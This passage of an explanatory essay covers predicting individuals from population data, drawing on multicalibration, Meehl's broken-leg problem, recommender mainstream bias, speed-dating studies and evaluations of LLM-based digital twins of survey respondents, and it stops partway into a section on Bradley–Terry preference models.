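Roth and Tolbert distinguish this problem about one person from the same problem at scale, where two equally good models disagree about many people. They show that the problem at scale can be solved by using the disagreement itself. The two guides disagree about older diners in the centre, so someone should count how many of those 100 people hate cheese. Ten do, which refutes the age guide for that group. The same check on younger suburban diners refutes the district guide. Correcting each guide's figure lowers its average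 squared error. In general, two models that often differ by a wide margin must give different averages for some large group, so data on that group will show that at least one is wrong. Repeating the process brings the models closer to agreement. Roth and Tolbert estimate that about 34,000 data points would be enough for two fairly accurate models to agree to within 5 percentage points on 95 per cent of cases, however detailed each person's record is.

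The models' predictions may match while still being wrong. After those two corrections, both guides still give older suburban diners a 30 per cent chance of hating cheese, though half of them do. Because the two guides now match, comparing them can't reveal the mistake.

Checking the average for older diners as a whole would catch the problem, because the corrected age guide predicts 20 per cent and the real figure is 30. Multicalibration requires a model's average prediction to match the real frequency in every group on a long list at once, including groups that overlap. Roth and Tolbert explain that such a model always exists, and that building one takes a manageable amount of data as long as no group on the list is too rare. But several models can meet this requirement. A guide that gave the four groups in the table 40, 20, 20 and 0 per cent, from top to bottom, would match the true rates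 for older, younger, suburban and central diners and still be wrong about every row.

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, ask what reconciling two models offers Kasey, a man in the 1 per cent of people about whom the models still disagree. They concede that they can say nothing about his true probability. But because few people are in his position, an institution can treat them with more care. It could send such cases to a panel of experts, or act on whichever prediction is better for the person. A restaurant guide could ask Kasey a question.

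That answer works for Kasey but doesn't help some of the people this argument began with. Four of the twenty diners with identical records hate cheese, and every sensible model gives each of the twenty a 20 per cent chance of hating it. Because the models agree, none of these diners would be flagged for extra care. Roth and colleagues give a weather example with the same structure. In one world, every day has a 50 per cent chance of rain. In another, God has chosen in advance, at random, which half of the days will be wet. You couldn't tell the two worlds apart from any record of past rain.

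Dawid doubts that there is a fact about one person's risk for the models to miss. If two forecasters use the same information and both pass every calibration test it allows, their forecasts must converge in the long run. But a forecaster could change the figures for a limited number of people without failing a test, so the theory doesn't determine any single person's risk. He concludes that "valid" risks are always relative to some body of information. Relative to their records, each of the twenty diners has a 20 per cent chance of hating cheese, but relative to what they know about themselves, four have a chance close to 100 per cent and the rest close to zero. Dawid advises using the richer information when it is available and not worrying about it when it isn't.

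### The broken leg

Meehl gave the standard example of how richer information can change a prediction. A sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84 per cent chance of going to the cinema on Friday. If the sociologist then learns that the professor broke his leg a few days ago and is in a hip cast, anyone would discard that estimate.

The equation left out broken legs because they are rare. But there are many rare facts, and together they may affect a lot of people. If there were 100 unrelated facts, each true of one person in a thousand, nearly one person in ten would have at least one. Grove and Meehl considered this one of the few interesting objections to relying on formulas.

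They also argued that experts see broken legs far too often. The expert and the formula are equally accurate when they agree, so any difference in their overall accuracy must come from the cases where the expert departs from the formula. If those departures were right more often than not, experts would be more accurate overall. The comparative studies show that experts aren't, so the departures tend to be mistakes. Experts don't notice because they remember the patients for whom the formula would have been wrong and forget those for whom overruling it was a mistake.

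The argument treats all departures from the formula together, but some kinds may be much better than others. Suppose an expert and a formula agree on 80 cases out of 100 and are right about 60 of those. In five of the 20 cases where they disagree, the expert has spotted a real broken leg and is right four times. In the other fifteen, the expert has just weighed the ordinary facts differently and is right four times. The formula is then right in 72 cases overall and the expert in 68. Someone who overruled the formula only for the five broken legs would be right in 75.

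Grove and Meehl suspected that most disagreements between experts and formulas came from experts weighing the usual facts badly or inconsistently, but they knew of no study that had separated these errors from deliberate departures. So the evidence that people see too many "broken legs", or exceptions that justify overruling a formula, is indirect, though it is a good reason for caution. Grove and Meehl recommended that experts overrule a formula only occasionally, in very clear cases.

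The broken leg is a clear case because both the fact and its effect are nearly certain. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone knows that a person in a hip cast can't easily go out. A parole board that releases a prisoner against the odds because he seems sincere has neither certainty, since it may be wrong about his sincerity and sincerity may not prevent crime. Bloom's dislike of cheese looks much more like the broken leg. He has had years to find out that he dislikes it, and nobody needs a theory to predict how he will feel in a restaurant that puts cheese in everything.

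### What a missing fact costs

Decision theory can be used to measure how much such a fact matters. Let X be everything the guide has observed about a person, and let U(a) be how well option a would turn out for them. Given X, the best advice is the option with the highest expected utility, E[U(a) | X], which is the probability-weighted average of U(a) over people with the record X.

Now let V be some further fact that the guide has not observed. If the guide could learn V before making each recommendation, it could choose the best option for each value of V. The loss from not observing it is the difference:

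average loss = E[ maxₐ E[U(a) | X, V] | X ] − maxₐ E[U(a) | X]

For the hundred diners, V is whether the person hates cheese. The guide would average 8.8 with V and 8.2 without it, so the loss is 0.6. It falls entirely on the ten cheese-haters, who each lose 6 points.

On average this loss can never be negative, because a guide that had V could still make the same recommendations as one without it. The loss is zero when V would not change the recommendation, however much V matters to the person in other ways. It is largest when A and B have the closest expected scores without V. If a proportion p of people with a given record hate cheese, the average loss is 6p for p up to one in four, where the guide recommends A, and 2(1 − p) above that, where it recommends B. The loss is therefore 0.6 points per person when p is 10 per cent, 1.2 when p is 20 per cent and 1.5 at the switching point. When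 p is 90 per cent it falls to 0.2, and the people who lose are the few cheese-lovers for whom the guide recommends B.

This gives the guide a rule for when to ask. If a question about cheese annoys every diner by the equivalent of 0.1 points, it is well worth asking when p is 10 per cent. If only one diner in a thousand has the aversion, the average loss from not asking is 0.006 points, so a guide that maximises the average shouldn't ask, even though that one diner still loses 6 points. A designer who applied this rule correctly to each rare fact on a long list could end up with a system that never asks about any of them, and the people affected might add up to a sizable minority. A single open question, such as "Is there anything you can't stand?", could cover many rare facts with the annoyance of only one question.

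### When to depart from the advice

The diner often already knows V. Someone who knows they hate cheese should go to B, even though the guide recommends A. They are still following the argument for averages, but applying it to a narrower group. People with the same record who also hate cheese give A an average rating of 1.

This reason no longer applies if the guide already has the fact. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they dislike cheese, then avoids a restaurant it suggests because Italian places tend to use a lot of cheese. The user may be counting the same fact twice, since the assistant may have picked that restaurant for its cheese-free menu. It makes sense to check before overruling the suggestion.

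A weaker piece of private evidence, such as a feeling that A isn't one's sort of place, should change the choice only if it is fairly informative. Before the hunch, the diner has a one in ten chance of hating A, and B becomes the better bet only when that chance exceeds one in four. The odds of hating A must therefore rise from 1:9 to above 1:3, so the hunch must be more than three times as common among people who go on to hate A as among people who go on to like it. If half the people who like A had the same doubts before their first visit, the hunch can't be that informative. But the diner doesn't need evidence as conclusive as a broken leg, because a bad evening at A is so much worse than a dull one at B that a 30 per cent chance of hating A is enough to make B the better choice.

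A person can also have reason to reject a recommendation when they have no information the recommender lacks, because the recommender may be maximising the wrong thing. Two friends who want to talk should choose a quiet restaurant, even if the booking site's predictions of how they would rate the food are perfectly calibrated.

The hardest case is a person who feels strongly that the advice is wrong for them but can't say why. The feeling may reflect something real that no record contains, or it may be the overconfidence that Grove and Meehl found in experts. They quote the economist William Stanley Jevons's remark that people "mark where they hit, and not where they miss". The person can test the hunch by writing it down before each visit, sometimes going anyway when little is at stake, and counting how often it was right.

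## How well data predict taste and attraction

People who distrust advice made for the average usually trust their own forecast instead. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) compared such forecasts with a single report from a stranger. In the study, 33 female students each had a five-minute speed date with a male student. According to Time, some of the women first saw the man's photograph and a short profile with his age, height, home town and favourite film, book and food. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a speed date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100.

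The women who had only the stranger's rating predicted their own enjoyment more accurately. In another experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about being evaluated by a peer, and the result was the same. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) reports a gain in accuracy of 30 to 60 per cent. Participants and independent judges had expected the profile or description to be more useful.

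The speed-dating comparison used only 25 predictions, so the exact size of the difference it found means little. The women had also never met the man, so they had very little to base a forecast on, and the result doesn't apply to something as familiar as cheese is to Bloom.

Yeomans, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Making sense of recommendations*, found that a recommender predicted which jokes a person would find funny more accurately than strangers, friends or family did. The experiment involved 33 jokes and 75 pairs of people, including spouses and close friends, according to *It's No Joke*. People were still reluctant to rely on the recommender.

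The recommender's advantage may not extend to people with unusual tastes. *Recommendation as Generalization* cites an experiment by Narayanashetty, Konstan and colleagues (2008) in which even strangers could outperform an automated recommender for users with atypical profiles.

### Following the crowd or following similar people

In *Social learning strategies for matters of taste*, Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog (2017) compared several ways of choosing which other people's opinions to rely on. Their data came from Jester, a website where visitors rated 100 jokes from −10 to +10, and they kept 14,000 people who had rated every joke. This let them hide some of a person's ratings, predict them and check the predictions against the real ones.

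The researchers divided the 14,000 people at random into communities of 250, about the number of stable relationships a person can maintain. Each simulated person had rated between 5 and 75 jokes and could use only the opinions of their own community. The researchers then used each strategy to predict which joke the person would rate higher in every pair drawn from 25 other jokes, so guessing would be right half the time. They repeated this 2,000 times with different communities and jokes.

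*You're special, but it doesn't matter if you're a greenhorn* (Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, 2015) describes a smaller version of the simulation and reports each strategy's average accuracy for the people with the most experience.

| Strategy | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Copy one random person | 54% |
| Use only the length of the joke | 57% |
| Copy the most similar person | 59% |
| Average everyone's ratings | 62% |
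| Average everyone whose past ratings agree at all with one's own | 63% |
| Average the ten most similar people, or weight everyone by similarity | 64% |
| Use one's own ratings of similar jokes | 65% |

One random person's opinion was barely more accurate than a coin toss here, and less useful than the length of the joke, so Gilbert's result doesn't carry over to everything people enjoy. Even with a long record of someone's ratings, the best personalised strategy was only 3 percentage points more accurate than using everyone's average.

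A crowd does better than one stranger because averaging cancels out individual quirks and keeps what people have in common. Suppose the ratings of any two people have the same correlation, ρ. The average rating of N other people then correlates with one's own by

ρ√N / √(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

In the Jester data, the average correlation between two people's ratings (ρ) was 0.11. The formula gives a correlation of 0.11 between one person's ratings and another's, 0.25 with the average ratings of ten others, and 0.33 with the average of the other 249 members of a community. As a check, Analytis and colleagues calculated that a person whose ratings exactly matched the average would have a correlation of 0.33 with other people. Averaging more people's ratings can't raise the correlation above the square root of ρ, which is also 0.33. A system can exceed that limit only by treating people differently.

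Müller-Trede and colleagues (2018) also studied crowds in matters of taste. As Analytis and colleagues describe their work, they analysed when people do better with several advisers, either similar to them or chosen at random, than with one. Their data on music and short films supported their predictions. They also examined whether people benefit from combining the crowd's opinion with their own forecast, which can be based on facts about the option.

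### Why newcomers do better with the average

Someone who has rated only a few jokes can't tell who shares their sense of humour. If two people's tastes are unrelated, a correlation calculated from n jokes will typically be wrong by about 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.33 for ten jokes and 0.12 for 75. But real differences in similarity are small, as a person's correlations with everyone else had an average standard deviation of only 0.13, even when calculated from all 100 jokes. After ten jokes, the person who seems most similar out of 249 has probably agreed by luck. Averaging everyone's ratings avoids this error because it doesn't require estimating similarity. Shrinkage helps people with short records for much the same reason.

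Strategies that mostly average other people's opinions were best for more than four fifths of people when they had the least experience, but for only a tenth once they had rated 75 jokes. Following the ten most similar people, or weighting everyone's opinions by similarity, began to work better than following the whole crowd after about 15 jokes.

Some people do worse by following the crowd from the start. For people with the most mainstream tastes, the crowd's average ratings correctly predicted which of two jokes they would prefer more than 70 per cent of the time. For the few whose ratings correlated negatively with other people's on average, the predictions were right less than half the time, so they would have done better by choosing the less popular joke in each pair.

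People with these alternative tastes did best by following a small group of similar people, even when they had little experience. But newcomers don't know whether they have such tastes, and ten ratings are too few to tell reliably, so following the crowd is still the better choice at first.

How well recommendations can eventually suit someone with unusual tastes also depends on whether anyone shares those tastes. Analytis and colleagues compared people who were equally far from the mainstream on average but differed in how much their similarity to others varied. Strategies based on similarity did up to 10 percentage points better for people who were much more similar to some peers than to others. It is therefore fairly easy to recommend jokes to someone with a strange sense of humour if a few others share it and the system has found them, but much harder if the person's ratings resemble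 nobody's.

These results come only from ratings of jokes, by the fifth of Jester's users who rated all 100. In real life, people's friends tend to resemble them. Analytis and colleagues expect this to make simple averaging harder to beat, because a person's circle of friends already excludes the most dissimilar people. They also argue that researchers should evaluate recommenders for each individual instead of reporting only average performance.

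### Mainstream bias in recommenders

Researchers who separate users by taste have found large gaps in accuracy. In *BiCoRec*, Muthivhi, van Zyl and Wang (2025) tested SASRec, a widely used model that predicts a person's next choice from the sequence of earlier ones. They hid each user's last choice and checked whether it appeared among the model's top ten recommendations. In one comparison, it appeared for about one in 21 users whose last choice was a popular item, but for only about one in 333 whose last choice was a niche item.

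This comparison may overstate the bias against niche users, because it classifies users by the same item the model has to predict. A fan of blockbusters who watches one obscure film counts as a niche user. The figures are clear evidence that niche items are hard to predict, but weaker evidence that the model repeatedly fails the same people.

Liu, Weis and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations*, used a more stable definition. They classed users as niche if the average popularity of everything they had chosen fell in the lower half. The following figures show the share of users' hidden choices that appeared in the top 20 recommendations of LightGCN, a fairly strong model. The last column shows the effect of reweighting, which makes niche items and very active users count for more in training.

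| Data | All users | Niche users | Niche users after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla (places visited) | 18.05% | 20.06% | 20.05% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 6.20% | 6.28% | 6.55% |
| Amazon (book reviews) | 3.49% | 3.15% | 3.16% |

Niche users were clearly worse off only for books. For places visited, they got better recommendations than the average user. Reweighting made little difference for niche users except on Yelp.

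With a simpler model, matrix factorisation, reweighting raised accuracy by 23 per cent on average for niche users and by 20 per cent for all users. But on every dataset, LightGCN without reweighting was still much more accurate for niche users. On Yelp, for instance, the simpler model found 2.7 per cent of their hidden choices before reweighting and 3.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 6.3 per cent for LightGCN without reweighting.

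Niche users can do well partly because many of them are very active. Liu and colleagues found that niche users with above-average activity made up about a quarter of users but made 38 to 45 per cent of all recorded choices. Their data also improved recommendations for everyone else. Niche users with little activity were about as numerous but made only 10 to 13 per cent of the choices. The accuracy figures above combine the two groups, so they may hide poor results for people with both unusual tastes and short histories.

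*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) compared the popularity of the recommender SASRec's suggestions with that of each user's past choices. The two matched well for places visited in Tokyo. On two sets of film ratings and one of beer reviews, the recommendations were mostly less popular than users' past choices, although critics often assume that recommenders fail people by suggesting things that are too popular. These recommendations were also too similar to one another in popularity, so someone who liked both popular and obscure items got too few of each.

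Pushing everyone's recommendations towards niche items therefore often made the fit worse. On two of the four datasets, a uniform push more than doubled the mismatch between recommendations and past choices. Adjusting the push to each user reduced the mismatch on all four, by 4 to 16 per cent. But matching the popularity of someone's past choices doesn't guarantee finding items that suit them, since a fan of obscure jazz may not like equally obscure heavy metal.

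People with niche tastes seem more likely to stop using a service. *Stay or Stray* (2026) reports that close to half of users who mostly chose niche items left, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. Poor recommendations could explain this, but so could a catalogue with little that these users wanted.

Language models may change the pattern, although it isn't yet clear in which direction. According to the survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), they often favour popular items less than older recommenders do, but they can also amplify this bias and add stereotypes of their own.

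### Why popular titles remain the default

The Netflix experiment shows how far ordinary improvements can reduce this problem. Aridor and colleagues tested changes that engineers had made to increase engagement, none of which targeted titles by popularity. An index of how concentrated recommendations were on a few titles still fell by 5.7 per cent, and the same index for what people watched fell by 1.2 per cent. People played something slightly more often per visit, and each finished about 1.3 per cent more titles.

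However, the titles people watched weren't clearly a better match on average. The share they watched for at least 30 minutes fell slightly, as did the share they rated positively. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to try extra titles they would otherwise have skipped, which lowered the average.

In their model, better software recommends the most popular title to fewer people, but still recommends it to viewers whose favourite it can't identify, who may then watch nothing. Suppose that, out of 100 viewers, 60 like a hit best, 30 a moderately popular title and 10 a niche title. If better software identifies the favourites of an extra tenth of each group, three more people get the moderately popular title and only one more gets the niche title. A company that tests each change by its effect on total viewing therefore has little reason to prioritise the niche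 title's fans, even if it isn't biased against them.

### Three parts of attraction

In *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?*, Joel, Eastwick and Finkel (2017) tested whether questionnaires can predict who will be attracted to whom. They studied 163 students who went speed-dating in 2005 and 187 who did so in 2007. Participants first spent half an hour answering questions on topics including their personality, values, looks and ideal partner. The researchers used 182 measures from these answers for the earlier group and 112 for the later one. A week or two later, each person had about 12 four-minute dates with people of the opposite sex and rated their desire for each partner from 1 to 9.

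A rating of this kind combines an overall average with three effects. Suppose the average rating across everybody is 5. Anna tends to like people and gives her dates an average of 6, so her *actor* effect is +1. Ben is popular and gets an average of 7, so his *partner* effect is +2. From these effects alone, we would expect Anna to rate Ben 8. She rates him 5, so the *relationship* effect, which is how she feels about Ben in particular, is −3.

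| Part of desire | What it measures | Share of the variation in ratings | How much of this part questionnaires predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | How much someone desires their dates in general | 12–14% | 4–18% |
| Partner | How much their dates desire them in general | 23–26% | 7–27% |
| Relationship | How much one person desires another beyond both of these | 31–36% | None |
| Measurement error | Everything else | 27–32% | – |

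Joel and colleagues used random forests, a machine-learning method that can detect complicated combinations of traits without researchers specifying them in advance. The lowest figures in the last column come from the strictest test, in which a model built from the 2005 data predicted the 2007 ratings. For the relationship part, most models did worse than predicting the same value for every couple.

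These results would leave a dating service with very little to personalise. Anna's own keenness is the same for every man she might meet, so it can't affect which of them the service should recommend. That leaves only the men's general popularity, which is the same for every woman. A service that used these models would therefore rank the men in the same order for all its female users, with the most desired at the top.

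The partner effect may also explain why a stranger's opinion helped Gilbert's speed daters but was almost useless for jokes. If about a quarter of the variation in desire comes from how attractive people find someone in general, two women's ratings of the same man should correlate at about 0.25. The average correlation between two people's ratings of jokes was 0.11. People seem to agree more about whom they like than about what is funny, although Gilbert asked about enjoyment of the date and Joel asked about desire.

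### What the failure of questionnaires shows

Joel and colleagues checked that their method could detect compatibility by simulating data in which desire depended on combinations of traits, and random forests found the pattern. The researchers also used people's impressions of each date, recorded just afterwards. These predicted 16 to 29 per cent of the relationship part of desire, so that part isn't just noise. The best predictor was a feeling of chemistry. But people reported chemistry and desire at the same moment, and the two are nearly the same thing, so this result is only weak evidence that anyone could have predicted desire beforehand.

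Eastwick, Joel and colleagues (2023) later found similar results over a longer period in *Predicting romantic interest during early relationship development*. They followed 208 single people for seven months, who reported on 1,065 potential partners. The study found only modest support for the idea that certain types of people are drawn to certain other types, and no support for the idea that people become more interested in someone who matches their stated ideals.

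This is good evidence against matching people by how they describe themselves and what they say they want. It also supports part of premise 4 in the argument about hidden values, since people evidently couldn't state what would attract them to one person more than another. But more or different data might still predict this. Joel and colleagues point out that compatibility might depend on many small effects, which would take many thousands of participants to detect. The students in their study were also similar in age, and a more varied group might show some predictable matching by age, religion or background.

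The experiment by Joel and colleagues also left out the kind of data that recommenders use most. A collaborative filter would use the opinions of women who had liked the same men as Anna, rather than her description of her ideal man. A single evening would probably have provided too little data to test this. Each person rated about 12 dates, while the similarity strategies for jokes needed about 15 ratings to beat the crowd. A dating app with hundreds of choices from each user could run a much better test.

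Even that test might fail, because some of the attraction may arise during the conversation. If Anna loses interest in Ben because he interrupts her, or warms to him because they discover that they dislike the same things, no record from before they met would contain the reason. A richer record could help only if it predicted how the conversation would go, and only as far as it did so. Otherwise, a dating service would do better to arrange many short meetings and ask people afterwards whom they want to see again.

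## How well AI models can stand in for one person

The speed daters spent half an hour on their questionnaires, but a language model can take in a much longer record, such as the transcript of a two-hour interview. A digital twin is an AI model that uses one real person's record to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin a "lossy representation" because no record captures a whole person, and its standard is only that a twin be close enough to be useful. An assistant could try out a restaurant or a job on a good twin before recommending it to the person.

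Building a twin usually doesn't require training a model. The researcher pastes the person's record into the model's prompt, tells the model to answer as that person and adds a new question. To test the twin, the researcher puts the same question to the real person and compares the answers.

### Why accuracy and correlation can disagree

Suppose five diners rate a restaurant from 1 to 7. One guide predicts the group's average rating for every diner. Another gets the differences between diners exactly right, but each of its predictions is 2 points too high.

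| | Five diners | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ratings | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | – | – |
| Guide that predicts the average | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Guide that is 2 points too high | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 0.67 | 1 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range. The first guide is wrong by 0.4 points on average, out of a possible 6, so it scores 0.93 without using any information about individual diners. Its individual-level correlation, which measures how closely predictions track the differences between people, is strictly undefined because the guide makes the same prediction for everyone, but researchers count it as zero. The second guide scores much worse on accuracy, although subtracting 2 from its predictions would make them perfect.

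### Twins built from interviews

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built AI twins of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours about their life, family and views, and the researchers gave the transcript to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The participants also answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, twice, two weeks apart.

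The twins gave the same answer as the real person 69 per cent of the time. People repeated their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time, so the twins were about 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. Twins that knew only a few demographic facts reached 71 per cent on the same measure.

In a later, retitled version of the paper, Park and colleagues repeated the test with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. They dropped 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions and added a useful baseline, which gives the most common answer to each question.

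| Prediction | Matches the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone is about 75 per cent as accurate as people are at repeating their own answers, so 85 per cent is less impressive than it sounds. But twins built from the interview close half of the gap between those two levels of accuracy, and twins built from both the interview and survey answers close two thirds of it. These twins clearly contained information about individuals.

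Part of the twins' success came from finding answers that people had already given in their interviews. The interviews contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and enough information to infer it for about four in ten. The twins did worse at economic games, in which people decide how much real money to share or invest. None of them predicted people's choices more closely than guessing the average choice in each game would have. After collecting the data, three of the researchers founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of this kind.

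### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins on mostly new questions in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They recruited 1,784 people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. These people then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article or apply for a job. The researchers preregistered the studies, publishing their plans in advance. The main results are for GPT-4.1.

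| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Individual-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | About 0 |

Judged by accuracy, the 500 answers were almost worthless, since they added only 0.002 to what 14 demographic facts achieved. They did raise the correlation by about a third. (The model that knew nothing about the person still scored 0.08 because some participants saw different versions of a question, and it could respond to those differences.)

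In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their sense of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. AI twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both people, while twins based on the full record might answer 3 and 5. All four answers are off by 1 point, but only the full-record twins put the two people in the right order.

A correlation of 0.20 is only slightly useful for telling people apart. If answers roughly follow a bell curve, twins' predictions with that correlation will correctly identify which of two random people gave the higher answer about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

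### Correlations across questions and across people

Park and colleagues reported much higher correlations in their original paper, including 0.66 for the economic games. Peng and colleagues point out that the two teams calculated different things. For each person, Park's team correlated the twin's answers with the person's own across several questions or games, while Peng's team correlated the answers across people for each question.

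An AI twin can score well on correlation across questions just by predicting what most people answer. Suppose the average answers to three questions are 2, 4 and 6, and the twin gives these answers for everyone. For a person who really answered 3, 4 and 7, the correlation across questions is 0.96. The correlation across people is zero for every question, because the twin's answers don't vary from person to person.

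The supplement to Park's later version gives both measures for the same economic games.

| Prediction | Across games, for each person | Across people, for each game |
|---|---|---|
| Twin with demographics only | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Twin with interview | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| The person, two weeks later | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The interview made the twins look worse on one measure and better on the other. The first measure reflects a restaurant guide's task of ranking several restaurants for one diner, but a guide that gave everyone the same ranking, based on popularity, could also score well on it. Testing whether personalisation adds anything requires removing each restaurant's average first.

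### What the twins miss

In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) split each answer to a survey or experiment into three parts, much as Joel and colleagues split romantic desire. One part is the average answer to the question, another is the person's general tendency to answer high or low, and the rest is the person's specific response to that question. As with Anna's dates, only the last part can make the best option differ between people.

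The team used data on 2,058 people who had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Of the variation around each question's average, 55 per cent was a stable response to the particular question, 6 per cent was a stable general tendency and 39 per cent was noise. Twins based on GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a tenth of the stable response to particular questions, while people's own earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58 per cent. Most of what the twins missed was therefore lasting rather than changes of mood.

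Ahn and colleagues also compared twins with a rule that predicts that each person will give the average of other people's answers. The rule was more accurate in all four of their datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. These twins used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, the much older GPT-3, and a version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on human answers.

The twins lost partly because they departed from the average too boldly. In Peng's studies their answers were typically spread 0.63 times as widely as people's. If a twin's predictions are centred correctly, have a spread of s relative to the real answers and correlate with them at r, then

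squared error, relative to predicting the average = 1 + s² − 2sr

With s at 0.63 and r at 0.2, the relative error is about 1.14, so the twin does 14 per cent worse than simply guessing the average. The error is smallest when s equals r, so a twin with a spread of 0.2 would have a relative error of 0.96, slightly better than guessing the average. Peng and colleagues count the narrow spread of twins' answers as a fault, and it is one for anyone who wants a lifelike sample of a population. But the spread is still too wide to give the best guess about one person.

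The average that twins' answers tend towards may also be wrong. In Peng's studies, the twins' mean answer to a question typically differed from the human mean by about a third of a standard deviation. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model given no information about the person than to the person's own.

Comparison with the average puts twins at a disadvantage in one respect, because the average requires other people's answers to the same question, while a twin can respond to a question nobody has answered yet. But shops and streaming services usually have other people's ratings, and these help a great deal. When Ahn and colleagues gave a simple regression the same personal records, plus other participants' answers to each question, it explained 9 per cent of the variation around the averages in Peng's studies, compared with the twins' 4 per cent. In the data with repeated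 answers, it explained 15 per cent, compared with 5. The records therefore contained information about each person that the models did not use.

### When the record fits the question

Twins do much better when their record covers the topic of the question. On ten questions about support for government policies, Ahn's twins recovered about a quarter of people's stable responses to particular questions, compared with less than 1% on 29 questions about other topics.

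Park's interviews covered many of the same areas of life as the survey, which probably explains much of the difference between Park's results and Peng's. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticised this overlap in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* and tried to avoid it. They interviewed 293 homeowners about windows and doors, then showed them real advertisements, mailers and marketing claims that the interviews hadn't covered. Twins built from the interviews predicted people's responses better than twins built from demographics alone.

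About half of the homeowners had talked to an AI interviewer based on GPT-5.1, which asked follow-up questions, while the others had answered a fixed list. The AI's interviews were longer and deeper but didn't lead to better predictions. Adding the person's response to one similar advertisement did improve predictions of their ratings. An assistant that wants to know whether someone will enjoy a restaurant may therefore learn more from one question about a similar restaurant than from months of conversation about work. (Nobody can ask such a question of a patient who has lost the ability to decide.)

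### People far from the average

A twin that leans towards typical answers should do worst for people who aren't typical. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues tested this with 125 Facebook users. They gave each user's posts to a model and had it fill in a personality questionnaire as that user. GPT-4's average error in predicting openness to experience was 0.50 on a scale from 1 to 5, lower than the error of a baseline that drew scores at random from a large population. But the error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter.

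The small error at the top shows that the model's typical answer matters as much as a person's distance from the middle. These users were unusually open, with a median of 4.25, so a model that described everyone as open would be about right for most of them. Even when GPT-4 saw no posts, its error was only slightly higher, at 0.58.

Di Cursi and colleagues tested only older models (GPT-4, Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B). Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar pattern with newer ones, including DeepSeek V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 Plus. The twins' answers tended to be too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. Some of this is unavoidable, because an extreme answer is often partly noise. But missing information also contributed, since the pattern was weaker when the model had a full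 record of the person or the parts of it most relevant to personality.

Peng's twins were also more accurate for people with higher incomes, more education and moderate political views. More information about each person can narrow such gaps. With demographics alone, Park's Claude Opus 5.5 twins were 6.9 percentage points more accurate for the best-predicted educational group than for the worst. With interviews and survey answers, the gap was 2.7 points.

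### Whether newer models know people better

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer models on a survey in which American Democrats and Republicans rated both parties and guessed how the other side would rate them. The test should have favoured the digital twins, because a person's party bears directly on these answers. The figures below show each model's average error in estimating how far one side exaggerated the other's hostility, and how well it tracked differences between individuals within the same group.

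| Older and newer model | Error in group results | Individual-level correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini → GPT-5.4 | 44.8 → 23.3 | 0.19 → 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 → 69.4 | 0.02 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B → Qwen3.8-27B | 18.0 → 15.8 | 0.20 → 0.19 |

All three newer models were better at predicting group results, and the GPT model's error nearly halved. They improved much less at predicting individuals, except for the Llama model, whose family started close to zero.

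Other comparisons support the same conclusion. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off had the highest correlation, at 0.23. Park's interview-based twins matched 68.9 per cent of answers when they ran on GPT-4o and 69.4 per cent when they ran on Claude Opus 5.5. The later test was probably harder, because it left out the questions that overlapped with the interview.

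Training models more directly on people's answers has mixed effects. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on their participants' own survey answers, and it reached 75.2 per cent, better than Opus 5.5. But when Ahn and colleagues compared two models before and after fine-tuning, both recovered less of people's responses to particular questions afterwards.

### How pooled votes favour the common answer

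Language models may also lean towards common answers because developers often train them on scores fitted to raters' choices between pairs of answers. A standard formula for fitting these scores, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every answer a strength and assumes that

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

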